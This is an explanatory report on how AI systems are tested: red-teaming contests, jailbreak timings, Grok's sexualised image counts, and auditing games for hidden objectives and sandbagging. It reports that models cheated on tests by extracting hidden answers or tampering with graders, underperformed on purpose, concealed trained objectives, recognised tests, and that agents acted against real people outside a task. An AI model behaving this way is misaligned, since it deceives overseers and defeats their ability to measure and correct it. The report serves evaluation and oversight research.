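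DistressBench, a newer test from the AI data company Scale AI, covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 35% of test conversations, the model recognised that the user was in crisis but never referred them to help such as a hotline, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). The problem was worst over several turns, where models offered only sympathy. McBain's scoring would have missed this failure, because a sympathetic reply with no dangerous information looks like a correct refusal.

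### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in posted photographs. Grok replied in public, so outsiders could collect the pictures without prompting it themselves. This also mattered legally, because in many countries a tester who asks a tool for a sexual image of a child commits a crime if the tool produces one. The British government had proposed an exemption for authorised testers just a month earlier, in November.

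Several groups produced counts from large sets of images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) uses 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests collected by AI Forensics, a European non-profit funded by foundations. The New York Times (2026) ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images.

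| Who counted | When Grok posted the images | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

CCDH estimated the total number of sexualised images by multiplying their share in its sample by the number of images Grok posted in the period, about 4.62 million. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000, which scales up to about 3.0 million. The sample included 101 images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

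With a random sample this large, the 95% margin of error for the first figure is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Labelling can introduce larger errors than sampling. CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort the images, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the model's F1 score was 95%. F1 combines *precision* (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with *recall* (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). The corrected total is the raw estimate multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, the errors cancel and the total stays at 3.0 million. But 91% precision with 99% recall also gives an F1 of about 95%, and the true total would then be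 about 2.8 million, or about 3.3 million if the two percentages were reversed. An error of that size is around eight times the sampling error, and its direction can't be determined from the F1 score alone. CCDH checked the flagged images of children by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover images the tool missed. Ages are also hard to judge from a picture.

The total number of images matters just as much, because a 10% error there makes the estimate 10% wrong.

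The definition of "sexualised" matters more than any of this. The Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of its images. That implies about 4.4 million images in all, close to CCDH's total for a slightly longer period. The two therefore roughly agree on how many images Grok produced but differ on which to count as sexualised. The figures for children also measure different things. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's 0.5%, but it counted young people in any image, while CCDH counted only those in sexualised images.

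None of these totals is a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the prompts or determined whether anyone had consented, so a picture that a woman requested of herself in a bikini would count toward the 3 million. But the sample left out whatever people made privately in Grok's own app. There is strong evidence that Grok made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, but not that three million people were undressed against their will.

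### What X and the authorities did

When the news agency AFP asked xAI about CCDH's figures, it got an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. X did change the product, first by limiting image generation to paying users. Lawfare criticised this as charging for the feature when X should have taken it offline. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X said in mid-January that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country.

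AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire was below 10% on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. The fix covered only the part of the product that outsiders could sample. Testers could still use Grok's own website and app to make images far more explicit than those on X.

By then France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, according to TechSpot. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X later that month. In November 2026 the American states of Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualised images of children, and Oregon also sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), CCDH says that *Fake Friend*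 is helping Oregon's case and that Virginia is also using CCDH's research. If so, the defendants' lawyers will probably examine the choice of prompts much more closely than any journalist did.

### What can happen to the testers

CCDH's ChatGPT prompts broke OpenAI's usage policies, which warn of "action against your account", but OpenAI took no action. That is poor enforcement if the user is a real child in danger, but it was lucky for the testers, who had no right to the accounts. But the image company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account in late 2023 after he showed that its tool would reproduce frames from well-known films. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform.

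The best-known ban involved New York University's Ad Observatory, which asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts, saying that the tool collected data without authorisation and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The Commission replied publicly that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, but Facebook kept the ban.

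In July 2023, X sued CCDH over its reports on hate speech. It claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping posts and had obtained other data through someone else's login, and that the reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. X did not claim defamation, which would have invited a dispute about whether the reports were true. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing CCDH for its speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The ruling is of limited help to other testers because a small group still has to pay for lawyers before it can win.

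In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he risked deportation. He sued, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or removing him. The government objected to campaigning about social media, not to AI testing, but CCDH does both.

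### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy for the first two dangers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers' terms commonly forbid users to get around safety measures, which is what testers do. Under the proposal, companies would make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research that follows set rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. A *technical safe harbour* would protect the tester's account. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or at least offer an independent appeal against a suspension. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

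One objection is that bad actors would claim protection too. Someone caught seeking instructions for a weapon could call it research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct that can be checked afterwards, such as whether the person reported the flaw and whether they harmed anybody. This works well for lawsuits. Companies rarely sue people who misuse chatbots, so they would give up little, and criminal law would still apply. The objection is stronger for accounts, because a suspension stops an attacker immediately and an appeal comes later. Vouching for researchers in advance would help, but it would favour academics over the campaign groups and journalists who ran most of the tests above.

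*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, discusses what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. Software companies have long had channels for reporting security holes, but AI developers' schemes often excluded reports of harmful answers, as OpenAI's original bug bounty did. The paper proposes a standard report form that records the version tested and how to reproduce the flaw, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre to pass each report to every company affected. The evidence on chatbots supports a shared centre, because a request disguised as fiction gets past many companies' models, and a tester who tells only OpenAI leaves the others exposed.

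Adoption has been patchy. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Most of the other promises that Longpre and colleagues reviewed covered only conventional security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many technology companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Clients that adopt it agree not to take legal action against such research.

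## Red-teaming competitions and government testing of safeguards

An organised red-teaming exercise normally has the developer's agreement, and sometimes the developer helps to pay for it, unlike a test from an ordinary user's account. Some are public contests with prizes, and others are tests by experts at government institutes. Attackers nearly always get past the safeguards eventually, so the informative results are how much effort they needed and whether anyone fixed the flaws afterwards.

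### The 2025 agent competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security start-up Gray Swan ran a public contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it look up records, send messages or buy things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Staff of Gray Swan and the institute published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025).

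The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and tested 22 models, some unreleased, from eight developers. In each scenario, the agent had written rules and simulated tools, and the attacker had a goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to make it charge $350. Participants did not know which company's model they were attacking.

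Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attack attempts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Participants broke every model repeatedly, and on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The success rate per session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attack was in material the agent was reading, such as a web page or an email. The higher rate is more worrying for a company that deploys agents, because it can vet its customers but not everything its agents will read.

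An AI judge scored each attempt, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts through a process that the British institute ran with its American counterpart. This probably made the count of successes a little too high, because participants had reason to appeal rejections but not undeserved wins. But lenient judging can't explain the overall result. Zou and colleagues put the successes through a stricter AI judge and replayed 4,700 that passed against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure was close to 100% for most models. All of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so someone starting without them would do worse.

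Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness. Newer models showed no clear advantage either, and extra reasoning time helped one Claude model slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best overall.

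In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute used attacks from the same contest, so this is not independent confirmation. The sample of about 20 models is also too small to rule out a moderate link. Still, buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

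### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that ranks named models. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Many of the attacks come from the company's contests, and it has held 19 since September 2024.

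Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The success rates for chemical and biological attempts were 1.4% and 2.9% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

A third benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. No attacker is involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model was tested in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five runs of every variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. OpenAI and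 Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Small differences at the top of this ranking are unreliable. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%, is therefore probably meaningless. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, although some models may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

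Gray Swan makes its money from AI security, so it gains when buyers worry about AI security. It has also taken sponsorship from companies it ranks. Google DeepMind, a sponsor in 2025, now has the worst cheating score on the list, which is some evidence against favouritism. But the questions are private, so outsiders can't check whether the scoring was fair.

The latest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Participants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, in 11.4%.

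### What a low failure rate is worth

How reassuring it is to find a failure rate of 0.3% in testing, or no failures at all, depends on how many conversations the product handles and who is having them.

If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the 3/*n* rule. A service with 100 million conversations could then have as many as 100,000 failures.

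Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attack that works 2% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same formula gives a rough estimate of a patient attacker's chance of success based on the Hazard Hunt figures.

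| Chance that one attempt works | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (most resistant model in Hazard Hunt) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (least resistant model in Hazard Hunt) | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the UK institute's first published tests, in May 2024, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers made the same attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If the tries were independent, an attack that worked only 37% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries about 90% of the time.

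Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An average success rate of 2% might mean that two attacks in every hundred always work and the other 98 never do. Someone who picks one attack and repeats it 100 times then has a 2% chance of success, not 87%. A company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests also limits how many tries an attacker gets. But attackers can also improve with practice. Gray Swan's contestants saw at once whether an attempt had worked and could adjust the next one, so their later attempts were probably better. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

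Attackers also undermine the 3/*n* rule. The rule holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of the ones the claim covers, but attackers deliberately search for messages that work. If one message in a billion always defeats a safeguard, a tester who samples 3,000 ordinary messages will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will hardly ever type it. But an attacker who finds it can use it in every conversation, so the safeguard fails 100% of the time for that person. If the attacker posts the message online, anyone who copies it can do the same.

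An attack that works on one company's model might also work on other companies' products. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too. So a random sample that turns up no failures is good evidence about ordinary users but very weak evidence about determined attackers. Contest results have the opposite limitation, because people competing for prizes don't behave like ordinary customers.

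### How long it takes an expert to get through

Because a failure rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, the UK institute measures how much work an attack takes. It looks for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets past a system's safeguards across a range of malicious requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

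The time needed to bypass safeguards had grown. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological weapons. On another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

The resulting 40-fold increase compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute found that progress was uneven, although the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as a change "between model generations", which makes it sound like an improvement across the industry. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and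 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that the newest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

The institute's 2026 results concern cyberattacks. In the spring, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, all of which OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety report on the later GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

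Six hours for cyberattacks may well be progress, even though the figure in the 2025 report was seven. The earlier figure was for biology, where companies had concentrated their efforts, and other subjects had sometimes taken only minutes. However, expert hours may soon be a poor measure of difficulty, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

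In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. An attacker could get this help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The UK institute had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch. OpenAI's fixes may explain the difference, but FAR.AI may also have put in less effort than a government team would, so its result doesn't show that the model would withstand other attacks.

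In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations outside their task. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and was able to resume most of the work by 1 October.

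### What developers receive, and what they fix

Developers learn much more from these tests than the public does. The UK institute works with companies to find and fix weaknesses, so the companies learn how an attack worked and can try to block it, while the public gets summary figures. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is reasonable because a published jailbreak would help attackers until the company blocked it.

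Withholding names is harder to justify. The trends report doesn't name the system whose safeguards testers broke in 10 minutes or the one that took them seven hours, so a hospital or bank choosing between the two can't use the result. The institute says the report is meant to show trends, not to compare developers. Companies also submit to its safeguard tests voluntarily, and one that expected public embarrassment might stop cooperating. This constrains the institute, but withholding names leaves customers relying on what companies choose to disclose.

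There is some evidence that companies fix flaws before release. OpenAI says that it reproduced the attacks the institute had reported on GPT-5.6 and mitigated them before launch, though the institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. No published outside test shows that either finished product resisted the attacks reported against it.

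In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined whether AI companies responded publicly to evaluators' findings. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and testing organisations, and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

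Companies may have quietly fixed some of the 86% of problems counted as having no response, because the study counted only concrete measures, such as new safeguards, that a company announced and explicitly linked to the finding. Outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, but companies could easily remove the doubt by announcing what they had changed without describing the attack. Government responses were only slightly more visible. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

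### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the American government, has published a series of evaluations of named Chinese models. It doesn't need the developers' cooperation because these models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. This also makes them harder to safeguard, because a user can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have.

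In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking and to hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent, and that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight like the DeepSeek models, is the fairest comparison for jailbreaking, because the other American models were closed and their developers can add protections around them.

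Later evaluations were less one-sided. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed." It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that its overall ability matched that of an American model from six months earlier.

There are good reasons to suspect that US government tests of Chinese models have political aims. The DeepSeek evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The plan also aims to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicised CAISI's results on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as proof that America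 is ahead. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the US government is considering restrictions on Chinese models, so an unfavourable report could help American companies keep out competitors.

Some of what CAISI measures also has little to do with safeguards. It tracks how often people download Chinese models, and NIST reports that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Censorship matters to users, but a government trying to discredit a rival's products would probably measure it too.

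None of this shows that the measurements are wrong, and outsiders can check them because anyone can download the same models. The UK institute made its own estimate and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was within that range, matching its cyber ability to that of an American model released four months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, rather than cyber ability alone. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

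The British results are a check on CAISI's measurements of ability. They are weaker evidence about its jailbreaking findings, and they can't show whether CAISI would publish an equally unflattering report about an American company's safeguards.

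## Do audit methods find what is there?

When testers find nothing wrong with an AI system, either it has no serious flaw or they missed one. Nobody has a list of a commercial product's real flaws, so outsiders can't tell which. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In these experiments, called auditing games, a *red team* trains the model, and a *blue team* investigates it and reports what it thinks is wrong.

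### One hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the automated grader that scores a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that such graders supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher marks if they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as particular habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

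Four teams then investigated. The three that had the model's weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that a person can label. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model through an API and did not find the objective.

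The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but only one team had the weaker access. The training data also included the invented documents, which described the biases in plain English, so the three winning teams were searching data that contained the answer. A commercial model's training data would seldom describe the model's flaws. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal information in its replies may reveal it in the user's message.

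### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and trained 56 models for it to examine. All were versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3, and each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invented citations about AI safety.

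The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
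| Chat and one special prompting technique | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the results of an automated audit by Anthropic's tool Petri | 30.9% |

The best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. But they did need more than a customer's account, because they force the first words of the model's reply, make the model write the user's message, or have it continue raw text outside the chat format, and consumer chatbots don't normally allow this. Ordinary chat is therefore the fairest guide to what testers can find from a user's account, and it failed to reveal the behaviour in nearly two out of three runs.

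White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the milder of two kinds of training to hide it. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than plain chat. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sometimes the investigator failed to use a good clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same tool, so the results don't show that white-box access is useless.

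The scoring also favoured the investigator by not penalising false alarms. Nine wrong guesses did not lower the score if the tenth was right, and because every model had a planted behaviour, the investigator never had to decide that a model was clean. A company would soon stop listening to a real auditor who raised nine false alarms for every true one.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a game that did penalise false alarms. It tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities could be released with weaker safeguards than it needed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm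 that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

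Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance. But five models are too few to show that the methods mislead, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time and at most two right half of the time. The result does show that a competent team with six weeks' worth of working hours could not be relied on.

Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked poorly for detecting sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, and can train it a little before measuring. This requires permission to train the model, which outside testers seldom get.

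### How automated auditors work

A human team that takes weeks to audit one model can't examine every new release. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate much of the work and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri is open-source, so outsiders can run it too.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an audit method that uses AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will flatter a user who is wrong." An *auditor* model turns this into a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test, writing the user's messages and faking the results of any tools. A *judge* model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other faults. People review the most worrying transcripts.

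*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor can normally roll a conversation back and try another approach. This makes Petri better at finding bad behaviour, but its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet that behaviour. The results also depend heavily on the choice of instructions, of which Anthropic's pilot used 111 across 14 models. In AuditBench, Petri found some behaviours that ordinary chat missed, such as agreeing with users who were wrong, but its standard instructions concentrated on dramatic opportunities for sabotage. The investigator did slightly worse with Petri's results than without them, because it relied on them too heavily and explored less on its own.

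Human review catches the judge's false alarms, but nobody reads most of the transcripts that the judge passed as harmless. Researchers can check the judge without human labels by testing it on two models when they already know which should score worse. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) did this with ordinary models and copies altered to remove their refusals. With a reliable auditor and judge, a transcript from an altered model scored higher on Petri's "concerning" scale than one from a normal model more than 99% of the time. Repeated runs gave the same ranking.

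That is an easy test, because a model that refuses nothing stands out. A judge could pass it and still miss a model that slants its policy advice. *When No Benchmark Exists* also notes two limits that Petri's developers reported. Scores change with the mix of instructions, so a comparison between two models means more than either model's score alone, and an audit can be only as good as the auditor model. So a company that reports its new model scoring better on Petri than its old one is giving useful information, but hasn't shown that the new model is safe.

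### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The results of these experiments apply to real audits only if a planted flaw is about as hard to find as one that arises by accident. Planted flaws may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a flaw through narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Auditors in a game also know that somebody has probably planted a flaw.

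A planted flaw can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But it might also resist the auditors' methods more actively than a password-locked model, so planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than real ones.

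AuditBench gives the best evidence that the planting method matters. With the best tool, the investigator found up to 86.6% of behaviours planted through documents. For behaviours planted through example conversations and hidden with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind, if either, resembles a natural flaw. Marks and colleagues had relied heavily on documents, so their three winning teams may have faced one of the easier kinds of planted behaviour. I would use the detection rates to compare tools on particular models, not to estimate the chance that a real audit finds a real problem.

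### A test that the model cheated on

A flaw that nobody had planted turned up in June 2026, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. It runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

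P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

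| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate already beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can make the model look weaker than it is, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about where the curve crosses 50%. That is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

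METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

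UK AISI also found cheating in its cyber tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and that the other four models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1%. When the institute asked the models afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half of the time. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success, so a test can overstate a model's abilities.

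METR found the clumsiness of the cheating somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI and METR could catch this, they would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that only pretended to share its developer's aims. That inference is reasonable for models that misbehave openly but much weaker for a model that is good at hiding. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

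### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found far fewer faults in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model it tested. *A Science of Scheming* summarises Apollo's results. In one test, Sol falsified data labels in 36% of runs, while Astra, tested in September 2026, did so in 0.17%. But Astra wrote in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

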